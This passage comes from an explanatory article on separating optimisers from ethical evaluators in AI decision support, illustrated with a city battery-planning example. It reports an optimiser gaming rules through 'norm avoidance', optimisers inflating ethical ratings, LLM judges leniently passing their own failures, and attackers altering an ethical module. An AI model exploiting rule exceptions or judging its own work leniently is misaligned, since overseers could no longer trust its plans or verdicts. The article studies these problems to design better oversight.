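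4. The moral advisor reviews the case and returns three things: the action taken, the kind of action that was expected (reporting the risk) and the reason (the harm was foreseeable).
5. The moral module compares this feedback with the set it had permitted. Reporting was not in the set, so the fault lies in the rules and not in the other two modules. It adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above every rule that applied in this case, which here means the privacy rule.

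If another patient sends the same message, the new reason overrides confidentiality and the system has to report the risk. A reader can easily see which rule changed and why, but the correction comes after the failure. Where a mistake could be fatal, the advisor needs to work through simulated cases before patients use the system. The new ranking also applies well beyond the case that prompted it, because any harm that counts as foreseeable, even minor harm, now outweighs privacy.

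In a later message, a patient announces the same plan and asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about wishes now conflicts with the rule about reporting harm, and no ranking settles which prevails. The moral module therefore permits both options and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. In the example, that module chooses to report, and the guard checks that the number to be called is an emergency number. The outcome is reassuring, but the component that pursues the agent's task has decided the hardest ethical question in the example. A decision-support system should instead refer unresolved conflicts between value criteria to the decision-maker.

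Jahn and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and leave the evaluation of GRACE to future work, including in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026. They plan to measure how much the ethical limits reduce performance and slow the system down, how reliably the system follows them, and how well it takes advice from real people. They cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for language models and one for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Published measurements appear to exist only for an earlier version of the reinforcement-learning implementation.

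### Should values shape the search or filter its results?

One objection to a separate evaluator is that it comes too late. It can only reject plans, whereas an optimiser that takes values into account from the start can look for plans that satisfy them. The reinforcement-learning prototype provides some evidence on this question, though from a simple simulation and not from ethical decision support.

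The prototype grew out of a design in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn, 2024). In that design, a "moral shield" limits an agent to actions that fit the reasons it has learned, and a moral judge corrects those reasons case by case. Dargasz built the prototype, described in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), for a simulated robot that delivers a package across a river. The robot might push somebody off a bridge, and people sometimes fall into the water and need rescuing. The agent has separate neural networks for delivery, rescue and collision avoidance, and ranked rules determine which duty applies.

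On one map, a person stood permanently on the bridge that offered the shortest route. When Dargasz switched on the shield, which enforced the ethical limit, only after training the delivery network, the robot kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and completed none of 1,000 deliveries. When the same shield was active during training, the robot learned to use the other bridge, completed all 1,000 deliveries and pushed nobody.

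Dargasz also compared the modular agent with an integrated one, which had one network and one reward combining delivery, rescue and not pushing. An algorithm set the reward weights so that the best policy would put the ethical duties first. The table shows how each agent did over 1,000 runs on the map it was trained on, and then on maps with one detail changed, before any retraining.

| Test | Modular agent | Integrated agent |
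|---|---|---|
| Familiar map: deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Familiar map: rescues, out of runs in which somebody fell in | 631 of 631 | 874 of 874 |
| Familiar map: people pushed | 44 | 0 |
| Danger spot moved: rescues, out of runs in which somebody fell in | 99 of 396 | 61 of 791 |
| Stationary person moved to the other bridge: deliveries | 1,000 | 477 |
| Stationary person moved to the other bridge: people pushed | 438 | 195 |

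The integrated agent did better on the familiar map. The modular agent pushed people 44 times, always when one person was drowning and another stood in the way, because the judge had taught it to rank rescue above not pushing. The integrated agent waited one step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time, which shows that a strict ranking of duties can miss an option that satisfies both. The integrated agent also learned where people fell in and waited there, whereas the modular agent had often finished its delivery before anybody fell.

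The ranking also took no account of probabilities. In a version with random outcomes, Dargasz started every run with one person drowning and another in the way on the bridge. When the drowning person had a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, the modular agent rescued 761 people in 1,000 runs and pushed 456 off the bridge. When the chance was 30 per cent, it rescued 413 and pushed 450. The agent followed the same rule in both cases, though many people would want to reconsider the risk to the person on the bridge once the rescue was more likely to fail than succeed.

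Both agents did badly when the map changed, but the modular one was easier to repair. After the danger spot moved, Dargasz retrained only the modular agent's rescue network, and the agent again rescued people reliably. The integrated agent needed new weights and complete retraining. On a larger map, calculating those weights exceeded the two-hour limit.

Even so, the modules were not fully separate. After the stationary person moved to the other bridge, retraining the collision network alone stopped the pushing, but deliveries fell to 586 because the delivery network still steered the robot toward the bridge that was now blocked. The robot delivered every package only after Dargasz retrained that network too. Similarly, a city that changes one ethical rule may need to rerun its whole search rather than just filter the old plans.

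An optimiser that is given the rules may learn to exploit their exceptions by creating the circumstances in which a rule no longer applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this *norm avoidance*. Suppose the city forbids new batteries on flood-prone land unless the site already has electrical equipment. An optimiser that plans in stages could put a cheap electrical cabinet on a flood-prone site in the first year and a large battery in the second. The plan would comply with the rule at every stage but defeat its purpose.

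The objection is therefore right that values should shape the search, but a later judgement is still necessary. The city should give the optimiser definite, stable requirements, such as safe voltages and minimum levels of service. The evaluator should then use other data to check whether these requirements are met, and judge criteria that the optimiser never received.

### The open agency model

Much larger systems can use the same division. Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes the *open agency model* for using advanced AI on consequential tasks. It is an alternative to the usual picture of a single agent that sets goals, makes plans and acts on them, possibly in ways that nobody else can inspect. In an open agency:

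1. people give goals to several generative models as prompts, and the models produce a range of plans;
2. various independent critics compare the plans and help people select one;
3. agents with specific tasks carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules;
4. independent monitors assess the results and guide revisions to the plan.

The components have to write down their plans so that others can act on them, and the evaluator can inspect what they write. Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. This rule is useful for the city because an optimiser could otherwise benefit from leaving out details that count against its plan.

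Drexler expects the open-agency model to suit long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. A single agent may be more efficient for driving a car, where decisions follow one another quickly. By that standard, choosing a plan for the grid calls for an open agency, while controlling the batteries from minute to minute may not.

Drexler's model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, and he warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One very capable language model could in principle propose the plans, criticise them and monitor the results, so splitting up a task need not mean using weaker components. However, separating the roles of proposer and critic does not make their errors independent, particularly if the same language model fills both.

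This matters more because an open agency discards most of the plans it generates, which leaves plenty of room for selection bias. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics, which is the right remedy, but the proposal is conceptual and does not test how independent such critics are.

### Returning plans for revision

Generating plans and then testing them is a much older idea than language models. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues adapted it to language models in a 2024 proposal called LLM-Modulo, in which a model drafts a plan and external critics examine it. Some critics check hard requirements, such as whether each step is possible when its turn comes, and others check preferences. The critics send their objections back to the model, which drafts again until the plan passes. Kambhampati argued for this design partly because the language models of the time planned poorly without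 help. That reason is weaker now, but the design still has an advantage however well the model plans, because an exact critic can guarantee that an accepted plan meets the requirements it checks.

The guarantee covers only what the critic checks, as a more recent system illustrates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built ValuePlanner for a simulated household robot that chooses its own goals according to seven values, including security, achievement and care for the home. It uses two kinds of test:

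- A language model proposes a list of goals, and a critic, also a language model, looks for ways to improve it. The designers instruct both to maximise the same quantity, the gain in each value multiplied by the weight that the robot's assigned personality gives to it.
- A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that achieves each goal. If none exists, the goal is unreachable from the robot's current situation, and the language model has to work out what went wrong.

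The planning program is a real check on feasibility because it uses exact search rather than a language model's judgement. The critic may well find a better list of goals, but it cannot independently evaluate the robot's values, because it is instructed to treat the same weighted sum as correct. If the weight on security is too low, the proposer and the critic will both accept an unsafe list.

In the simplest form of the loop, one model criticises its own work. Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues tested this with six language models in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*. Each model drafted an answer as a helpful assistant, then switched to the role of a critical evaluator within the same response and could revise the draft. The researchers gave the evaluator ethical, legal or psychological principles, or simply told it to reflect. They tested the models on harmful requests and on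 questions with known answers, not on plans.

The results depended heavily on the task. With psychological principles, one version of Google's Gemma model gained 6.1 percentage points on questions that invite common misconceptions but lost 6.1 points on questions about social bias. DeepSeek-V3 changed 99 of its answers on the bias questions. It improved 28 of them, and in the other 71 it replaced a correct answer with "cannot be determined". An evaluator that did this might report to the council that the district harmed by a plan cannot be determined, even when the outage data make it clear.

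Self-criticism was more useful against harmful requests. With ethical principles, the share of DeepSeek-V3's formatted responses that complied with a harmful request fell from 73 per cent for drafts to 9 per cent for final answers. With simple reflection, it fell from 32 to 26 per cent. Because the drafts differed greatly between the two conditions, the final rates are a fairer comparison than the size of each fall, and the final rate was still lower with ethical principles. A model can therefore catch some of its own violations, particularly flagrant ones, but Li-Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that models often miss errors in their own output that they detect in somebody else's.

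For the city, exact critics belong inside the optimisation loop. They can send back a plan that overloads a power line as often as necessary, because a plan that passes an exact test meets the limit, as far as the grid model is accurate. Ethical ratings are less exact, and an optimiser that revises plans against them may learn to raise the ratings without making the plans more ethical. The ethical evaluator should therefore rate the plans after the revisions are finished. If the council sends a plan back on ethical grounds, a different evaluator should judge the new version.

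### Would a model with good values need a judge?

Developers already try to train values into language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Constitutional AI*, developers write principles and train the model with feedback based on them. If such training succeeded, the optimiser would propose only plans it had already judged acceptable, and a second evaluation might add work without improving the plans.

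The therapy example gives this view some support. The moral module did nothing because nobody had written a rule about harm, while a model trained broadly on what matters to people might well have detected the danger in the patient's message. A list of explicit rules will always have gaps, and general training may cover many of them.

Jahn and colleagues reply that human feedback captures complex values imperfectly and that Constitutional AI relies on neural reasoning that nobody can inspect. They also point to Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from the public and predicted people's judgements accurately, but had systematic biases. These are good reasons to want a system whose reasoning people can read and challenge, but they do not show that a separate module makes better decisions. Nobody has yet tested GRACE against a model with trained-in values.

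Selection bias can arise even when an optimiser has good values. An optimiser that gives fairness exactly the same weight as the council does still has to estimate how fair each plan is, so the plan it selects will probably look fairer than it is. The city therefore needs a second judgement, and another copy of the same model could share its mistakes as well as its good values.

Training the optimiser to have good values is still worthwhile when there is a separate evaluator. A well-trained optimiser should propose fewer harmful plans, which leaves fewer for the evaluator to miss. Drexler makes a similar case for open agencies, arguing that separate roles and small steps can make imperfect alignment techniques more effective.

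### Who can change the ethical module

A separate ethical module puts the system's values in one place, where somebody can alter them. The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield raised this problem in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). An ethical robot has to predict which actions will help or harm a person, and the same predictions can guide a robot built to do harm. In three experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield found it easy to turn an ethical robot into a competitive or even aggressive one. They still favoured building ethical robots, but concluded that preventing misuse would require law and governance as well as engineering.

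GRACE has the same weakness. If somebody ranked privacy above reporting harm again, the therapy assistant would go back to doing nothing, and the guard would enforce the altered rule just as it enforced the original. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the evaluation by changing only the data it relies on. If an official removed the eastern district from the city's list of under-served areas, an evaluator with sound criteria would approve plans that neglect it.

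Training the values into a single model would not solve this, since anyone who can retrain the model can change its values too. The change would also be harder to find among millions of parameters than in a list of rules, which an auditor can compare line by line with the version the council approved. An explicit module is easier to alter but also easier to inspect, and the ease of inspection helps only if someone makes the comparison.

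The accounting rule of separation of duties applies here too. The team that runs the optimiser should not be able to edit the value criteria, the list of districts or the final check. Any change to these should require the council's approval and a record of who made it and why. After each change, the city can rerun the evaluator on a fixed set of old plans and investigate every verdict that differs.

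Legitimate corrections need similar care. Dargasz argues that no arbitrary person or group should be able to impose its moral convictions on a system, and that public opinion alone is a doubtful basis for the system's authority. In GRACE, the moral advisor has the final say, and criticism of a single case can change how rules are ranked in every later case. Before such a change takes effect, a second person should see which past decisions it would have reversed.

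## Turning values into tests an evaluator can apply

Before an evaluator can apply a value such as "protect the under-served districts first" to a plan, somebody has to decide what protection means, how to measure it, and how much the city would give up for it. This means choosing observable outcomes, collecting stakeholders' judgements on them, and writing down what the outcomes fail to measure.

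### From a statement to a verdict

An evaluator can often measure the same value in several ways, which may rank plans differently. A battery could keep 40 per cent of a district's load running for an hour, or 10 per cent for four hours. The first plan looks better if the city measures the share of load protected, but the second may be better for somebody who depends on a ventilator.

The city also has to choose how to express the verdict. *Decisional value scores* (Waters, Mapp and Honenberger, 2024) distinguishes a pass or fail from a graded score, and describes ways to combine the scores of many decisions, such as a total, an average or the share that pass. A combined score can hide who is affected by the failures. If the software that runs the city's batteries makes 1,000 decisions a year and 990 pass, its score is 99 per cent, even if all ten failures cut off the same district. Waters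 and colleagues also warn that people may never agree on what a concept such as fairness means, and that many ethical metrics are only proxies for what people value.

For the grid, the result might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Value statement | Observable outcome | Verdict | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the under-served districts first | Share of each district's load with backup power | Graded, with a minimum of 30% | Which households get the power |
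| Keep people safe in a heatwave | Cooling centres with backup power, out of 6 | Pass with 4 or more | Whether frail residents can reach a centre |
| Share the disruption of building work fairly | Months of work near homes, by district | Graded | Resentment left by earlier projects |

The council should receive the last column with the verdicts. Otherwise, a plan that passes every test will appear to satisfy every value.

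### How SEED-SET learns what a stakeholder prefers

SEED-SET, the testing method behind the grid example, separates measured outcomes from judgements about them. It uses two *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that predict a value from earlier observations and give the uncertainty of each prediction.

- The *outcome model* predicts measured outcomes, y, from a description of a scenario, x. On the larger of two test grids, x contains 40 numbers, two for each of the 20 sites. The outcomes are the four that the grid simulation measures: voltage fairness, cost, priority (service to under-served areas) and resilience.
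- The *preference model* predicts how much a stakeholder likes a set of outcomes. It gives each set a score, h(y), that nobody can observe directly.

This division reduces the number of judgements needed, because the preference model has to learn from four outcomes instead of 40 technical settings. The outcomes are also easier for people to judge. A resident can say whether a cheaper plan justifies less reliable power, but probably has no opinion on the voltage support at site 14.

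SEED-SET learns h by *pairwise elicitation*. It presents the outcomes of two scenarios and asks which is better, so nobody has to put a number on fairness. Parashar and colleagues assume that answers follow this rule:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((h(y₁) − h(y₂)) / (√2 λ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ sets how noisy the answers are. If two sets of outcomes are equally good, the stakeholder is equally likely to pick either. If their scores differ by √2 λ, the stakeholder picks the better one 84 per cent of the time.

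For the grid, the process starts with ten random comparisons. SEED-SET then selects two new scenarios, simulates them, obtains a judgement on the results and updates both models. It repeats this until the testing budget runs out. To select the scenarios, it maximises the sum of three terms:

1. **Information about outcomes.** This term is high where the outcome model is uncertain. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, the researchers' own introduction to the method, gives it as ½ log(1 + σ²/η²), summed over the outcomes, where σ is the model's uncertainty and η is the measurement noise. With natural logarithms, an outcome contributes 0.35 when σ equals η and 1.15 when σ is three times as large.
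2. **Information about preferences.** This term is high where the preference model cannot tell which outcomes the stakeholder would choose. If one plan is better in every respect, the answer is predictable and teaches the model almost nothing.
3. **Expected preference.** This term is high where the current model predicts a high h, so it directs the search towards scenarios that the stakeholder is likely to prefer.

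SEED-SET would map the whole range of outcomes, including many that nobody cares about, if it used only the first two terms. If it used only the third, it might settle too early on a region that looked good after a few comparisons.

SEED-SET audits a system whose behaviour stays fixed during the test. It searches for informative cases rather than a plan to recommend, and according to the introduction to the method, people judge the system. The distinction between cases and plans is less clear in the grid experiments, where each scenario is itself a plan for placing equipment, so searching for scenarios with a high h means searching for plans the stakeholder would like. If the city used SEED-SET to choose its plan, the method would be an optimiser, and the city would need a separate evaluator.

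Because of the third term, the wording of the question also determines what the audit finds. If a stakeholder picks the better of two plans, the search moves towards good plans and finds failures only incidentally. To look for plans that neglect the eastern district, the city should ask which plan treats the district worse.

### What the experiments tested

Parashar and colleagues tested SEED-SET on two standard models of power networks, with 5 and 30 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. They also tested it on a simulated drone that looks for fires and decides whether to spray retardant or keep exploring. OpenAI's GPT-4o stood in for the stakeholders throughout. Because no true measure of ethical preference existed, the researchers wrote a formula to score the scenarios each method found.

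| Experiment | Numbers describing a scenario | Instruction to GPT-4o | Formula for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus grid | 10 | Put priority first, then low cost | Priority − 0.5 × cost |
| 30-bus grid | 40 | The same | The same |
| Fire rescue | 30, of which 9 matter | Prefer more retardant damage and a higher risk of spread | Retardant damage + spread factor |

The fire-rescue instruction assigns higher scores to worse outcomes because the aim was to find difficult cases for the drone. A high score therefore means a severe test in the fire experiment, but a promising plan on the grid.

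The researchers compared SEED-SET with several alternatives, running each method with five random seeds. One alternative chose scenarios at random, another used a single Gaussian process to predict preferences directly from scenario settings, and two learned a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios, one straight and one curved. SEED-SET had the highest preference scores on both grids and in the fire experiment. The single Gaussian process beat random choice on the small grid but failed on the large one, which supports the case for modelling outcomes separately. On the small grid, SEED-SET also did better than four versions of an earlier method that alternates between learning preferences and running experiments.

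Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many optimal test cases as the alternatives, and 1.25 times the coverage of the possible scenarios. "Optimal" means in the top tenth by preference score, so the first figure measures how efficiently the search finds cases that score highly under the formula. In the fire experiment, the full method also did better than versions without the preference term or without the two information terms, but it only slightly outperformed the version that used preference alone.

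These results cover only searching in simulations. They don't show that the scenarios help anyone make better decisions, and MIT News reports that the researchers still need a user study to find that out.

### A winning plan with poor fairness and resilience

The full grid formula gives a weight to each of the four outcomes:

Score = 0 × fairness − 0.5 × cost + 1 × priority + 0 × resilience

This example applies it to two invented plans. Fairness and resilience are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and cost and priority are in arbitrary units.

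| Plan | Fairness | Cost | Priority | Resilience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.95 | 4 | 5 | 0.98 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| E | 0.40 | 4 | 6 | 0.55 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

Plan E wins, although its voltages are far less even and stay within safe limits only 55 per cent of the time when demand shifts or a line fails. Its score would still be 4 if fairness and resilience both fell to zero. GPT-4o was likewise instructed to ignore these two outcomes, so the stand-in would not mark the plan down for them.

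Parashar and colleagues chose these weights to test the search and do not claim that the criteria are right. A city that copied the formula would be making that claim. It could avoid this by setting minimum levels for fairness and resilience, then scoring only the plans that meet them.

The formula also differs from the instruction it is supposed to represent. GPT-4o had to choose the plan with the higher priority, or the cheaper plan if the priorities were within 0.5 of each other. Suppose plan F has a priority of 6 and a cost of 8. It scores 6 − 4 = 2 under the formula and loses to plan D, but it wins under the instruction because its priority is a full point higher than plan D's, so cost isn't considered.

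The instruction can also produce circular preferences. For example, three plans might have priorities of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8 and costs of 1, 2 and 3. The first beats the second because their priorities differ by only 0.4 and it is cheaper. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first because its priority is 0.8 higher. No set of scores can represent these choices, yet the preference model relies on such scores existing.

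How much this matters depends on how often the search compares plans like these. To check the formula, Parashar and colleagues treated sets of outcomes as players in a tournament, had GPT-4o pick the winner of each match and calculated skill ratings from the results. The ratings followed roughly the same trends as the formula, so the discrepancy probably did not reverse the main result. But because GPT-4o judged these matches too, the check shows only that the formula approximates GPT-4o's choices, and not that it approximates any resident's.

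### What the method takes for granted

SEED-SET requires a complete list of outcomes before testing starts. If the list leaves out cooling centres, two plans that differ only in heatwave protection will look identical to the stakeholder, however many comparisons they make. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete list can make the tests inaccurate. The city can reduce this risk by letting people answer "I need to know something else" and recording what they ask for.

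The method also assumes that people report their preferences honestly, which is doubtful when their answers affect who gets the equipment. A company that sells electricity might exaggerate how much it cares about cost, and a residents' group might reject every plan that does not favour its own district.

Finally, it assumes that each person judges by a fixed standard, with some random noise. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people over two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs. In their second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time for uncontroversial pairs, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time for controversial ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants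 changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

This creates a difficulty for SEED-SET, because its second term favours comparisons whose answers are hard for the model to predict. These are likely to include many of the close trade-offs on which people are least consistent. The model allows for random noise, but Keswani and colleagues found that some people considered fewer factors as the sessions went on. A resident who does this may be tired or may have worked out what matters most, and the city can't tell which from the choices alone. It should repeat some pairs and, when an answer changes, ask the resident why.

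A whole group's standards can also shift over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers fitted a language-model evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas and used it to select new ideas. People rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but over the same period their rating of an unchanged control idea rose by 0.44 points. After the researchers adjusted for this drift, no clear improvement remained. The city could include the same old plan in every session to check whether the judges' standards have shifted, and take any shift into account when comparing new plans with earlier ones.

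### Can a language model stand in for stakeholders?

MIT News explains that the researchers used a language model because people who judge hundreds or thousands of scenarios get tired and become inconsistent. That difficulty is real, but in the grid experiments GPT-4o only had to compare eight numbers using a rule it was given, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. The experiments therefore tested whether the search could learn from such answers, not whether GPT-4o's judgments reflect what residents value.

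The robustness tests have the same limitation. In the fire experiment, the average score was 5.23 in the standard set-up, 5.26 across three versions of the prompt and 5.37 across three models, with standard deviations of about 0.56. All three models came from OpenAI, and the criterion specified almost exactly what to prefer.

Parashar and colleagues also made one comparison with human data, on travel between Sydney and Melbourne. GPT-4o received 12 people's records as examples, then judged which of two simulated travellers was more likely to fly. The travellers it picked resembled real air passengers in journey time and party size, but their average waiting time was 87, compared with 47 for real passengers, a difference the researchers attribute to their simulator. The test concerned how people travel, not what they think is fair.

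Predicting a stakeholder's answer without a rule is harder for a stand-in. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested this in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using surveys on many subjects. Language models predicted fairly well which questions would get higher average answers, with a correlation of 0.77 in one dataset, but they were poor at predicting how a particular person would differ from the average. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

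Much of the variation the models missed was stable. In a survey that asked people the same questions twice, 61 per cent of the variation around the average persisted. Most of this stable variation was in people's views on particular questions, and the model recovered only about a tenth of that part. Describing each person in more detail helped a little, but training two models on human answers made them worse at this task. The model did better on questions about support for policies, where it recovered roughly a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation. For the city, a stand-in may give a usable first estimate of the average view, but it cannot replace asking the people in the eastern district.

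Using language models as stand-ins for people can also hide disagreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with eight language models on 14 choices between patients. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 3 per cent of GPT-4o's. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when given that option. A council that relied on such answers might believe that its residents nearly all agreed. Training the models on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express more indecision, though they still did not match people's uncertainty.

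Language models can judge moral violations inconsistently, although the introduction to SEED-SET suggests that they avoid the inconsistency of human judges. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by asking which of two moral violations was worse, without giving a rule for ranking them. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs. In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking, but in only eight did the model follow the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models answered without reasoning first, so models that reason may do better.

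Averaging concealed these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have tidy, very similar rankings. For three of them, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The city should therefore check each set of a stand-in's answers for circles before combining them.

SEED-SET learns efficiently from well-chosen comparisons, which makes it more practical to ask real people and use fewer stand-ins. Participants in the kidney studies judged 60 pairs in a session. A language model could then extend a group's answers to further plans, provided that it first predicts some of the group's withheld answers better than a simple baseline, but people should still judge the close cases.

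### Keeping conflicting stakeholders apart

Different stakeholders can apply different criteria to the same outcomes. Parashar and colleagues simulated one stakeholder who favoured priority and another who favoured low cost. Modelling their preferences separately made the conflict visible, because the first stakeholder's best plan was high in both priority and cost, while the second's was low in both.

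In another test, a single prompt asked the language model for a fair compromise between four stakeholders. The policymaker and the community advocate cared about fairness and priority, the market operator cared about cost, and the utility operator cared about resilience and cost. When the researchers removed cost from the utility operator's concerns, the search moved to plans with much higher cost and priority.

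The shift is reasonable, since one stakeholder had stopped asking for low cost. But nobody had decided how much weight cost should have in the compromise. That weight apparently depended on how many lists mentioned cost, so an organisation might gain influence by entering two representatives with the same concern. The language model also settled the conflict within its answer, so the council could not see which group had lost.

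Adding up the scores from separate preference models is not neutral either. Pairwise choices show the strength of a person's preference only relative to the noise in their answers. If λ is the same in every model, a group that answers consistently will get larger gaps between its scores than one that answers less consistently. A simple sum would then give the consistent group more influence, even if the other group had more at stake.

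The city should instead fit a separate model for each group and give the council each group's verdict on each plan. If the community advocate rejects plan E and the market operator ranks it first, the council has to decide between them. It can adopt a rule, such as refusing any plan that leaves a group worse off than it is today, but it should adopt the rule openly and before the groups judge the plans.

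### Who writes the criteria, and when

The council has to approve the criteria, but it should write them with residents and engineers. Residents know what an outage does to a household, and engineers know which outcomes the city can measure. A language model can help find criteria they have missed. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which concerns the evaluation of language-model output, suggests using models to propose generic checks and to help people turn their statements into more objective criteria. The team that runs the optimiser can advise on what the simulation can calculate, but it has an incentive to favour criteria that its plans already meet.

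It matters when criteria are set, because people can adjust them to fit an option they already like. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an experiment in which students chose between a man and a woman for the post of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. On average the students favoured the man, whichever quality he had. This bias was smaller when they had to decide before seeing the candidates which quality mattered more.

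Other studies of human judgement support fixing criteria early. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a systematic review, found that seven of eight interventions that added structure to decisions were effective. In one, evaluators weighted the selection criteria before reading job applications, which removed the gender preference that male raters usually showed. Most of these studies concerned hiring, and none concerned infrastructure. But a council member could just as easily decide that resilience is important after seeing that a favoured plan is resilient.

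The main argument against fixing criteria is that people often don't know what they care about until they see examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. Developers repeatedly revised their criteria while grading language-model outputs, and the grading helped them do so. A council that fixed its criteria too early might never think of cooling centres. However, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* questions how much of this drift is real learning and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people happen to see.

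The city can get most of the benefit of both approaches by practising on plans that are not up for decision, such as old proposals or another city's designs:

1. Stakeholders judge the practice plans, explain their choices and revise the criteria.
2. Two people apply the criteria separately to further practice plans. Where they disagree, they clarify the wording.
3. The council approves a dated version, including any weights and minimum levels, before anyone sees the optimiser's shortlist.
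4. If the shortlist reveals a consideration that everyone missed, the council may add it. The evaluator then applies it to every plan, including those already rejected, and reports the verdicts under both versions.

The last step allows the criteria to be corrected but makes late changes visible. If plan C ranks first only because of a criterion that somebody added after seeing the plan, the council should know that before it votes.

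## What the evaluator must not share with the optimiser

An evaluator can apply the council's approved criteria to every plan and still pass the ones that the optimiser has misjudged. This happens when the same fault affects both components. They may run on related language models, have the same people in charge, read the same data or use the same faulty measure. Each kind of sharing needs its own remedy, and every remedy has drawbacks.

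| What they share | How the evaluator repeats the error | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or training | It overrates work like its own, or fails on the same hard questions | An unrelated model | Fewer candidates, some of them weaker |
| Incentives and authority | People who want the plan approved choose, pay or adjust the evaluator | Outside assignment, fixed pay and spot checks | A separate budget and staff |
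| Information | One false forecast reaches both | Separate data and a separate outcome model | Data collection, and disagreements to investigate |
| Measure | Both accurately measure the wrong thing | A second measure of the same value | Conflicts that people have to settle |

No study has tested these remedies in a complete ethical decision-support system. The evidence on shared models comes from general research on language-model judges, and the evidence on shared incentives comes from human auditing. There is less evidence on shared information and shared measures.

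### The same model, or a relative of it

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models acting as judges favoured their own summaries of news articles, and that this *self-preference* was correlated with an ability to recognise their own writing. A judge may be right to prefer its own work if that work is better, so later studies focus on cases where the judge's own output is known to be worse.

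Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models produce answers and then judge them against one requirement at a time. In two of the three sets of tasks, a program could check every requirement, such as whether a text avoided commas or a piece of code passed a test. The researchers measured self-preference by dividing the rate at which a judge passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed failures by models from other families (a family is the related models that one developer releases). A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that passes 9 in 100 of its own failures and 6 in 100 of the others has a ratio of 1.5.

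On the programming tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, with verdicts that matched the test results 97 per cent of the time, but it was far more likely to make mistakes on its own code. A council that looked only at accuracy might well choose GPT-5 to check plans that GPT-5 had written.

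To test whether GPT-5's failures were simply subtle enough to fool any judge, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all 12 judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero only in the easiest. By contrast, the largest Qwen model was, if anything, slightly harsher on its own code. On simple formatting instructions, most judges' ratios were close to 1.

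The third set of tasks, on medical advice, is closer to ethical judgement because no program can determine whether an answer is good. On these tasks, GPT-5 gave itself over 4 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, measured against the majority vote of five other judges. Self-preference was stronger for requirements about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. Many value criteria for the grid would resemble the communication and referral requirements.

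#### How much of this is self-preference?

A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong one, which can look like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured whether the judge was as likely to vote for it. Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

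In a repeat of the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points *less* likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. Some self-preference remained in other tests. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, a large Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average 62 per cent chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

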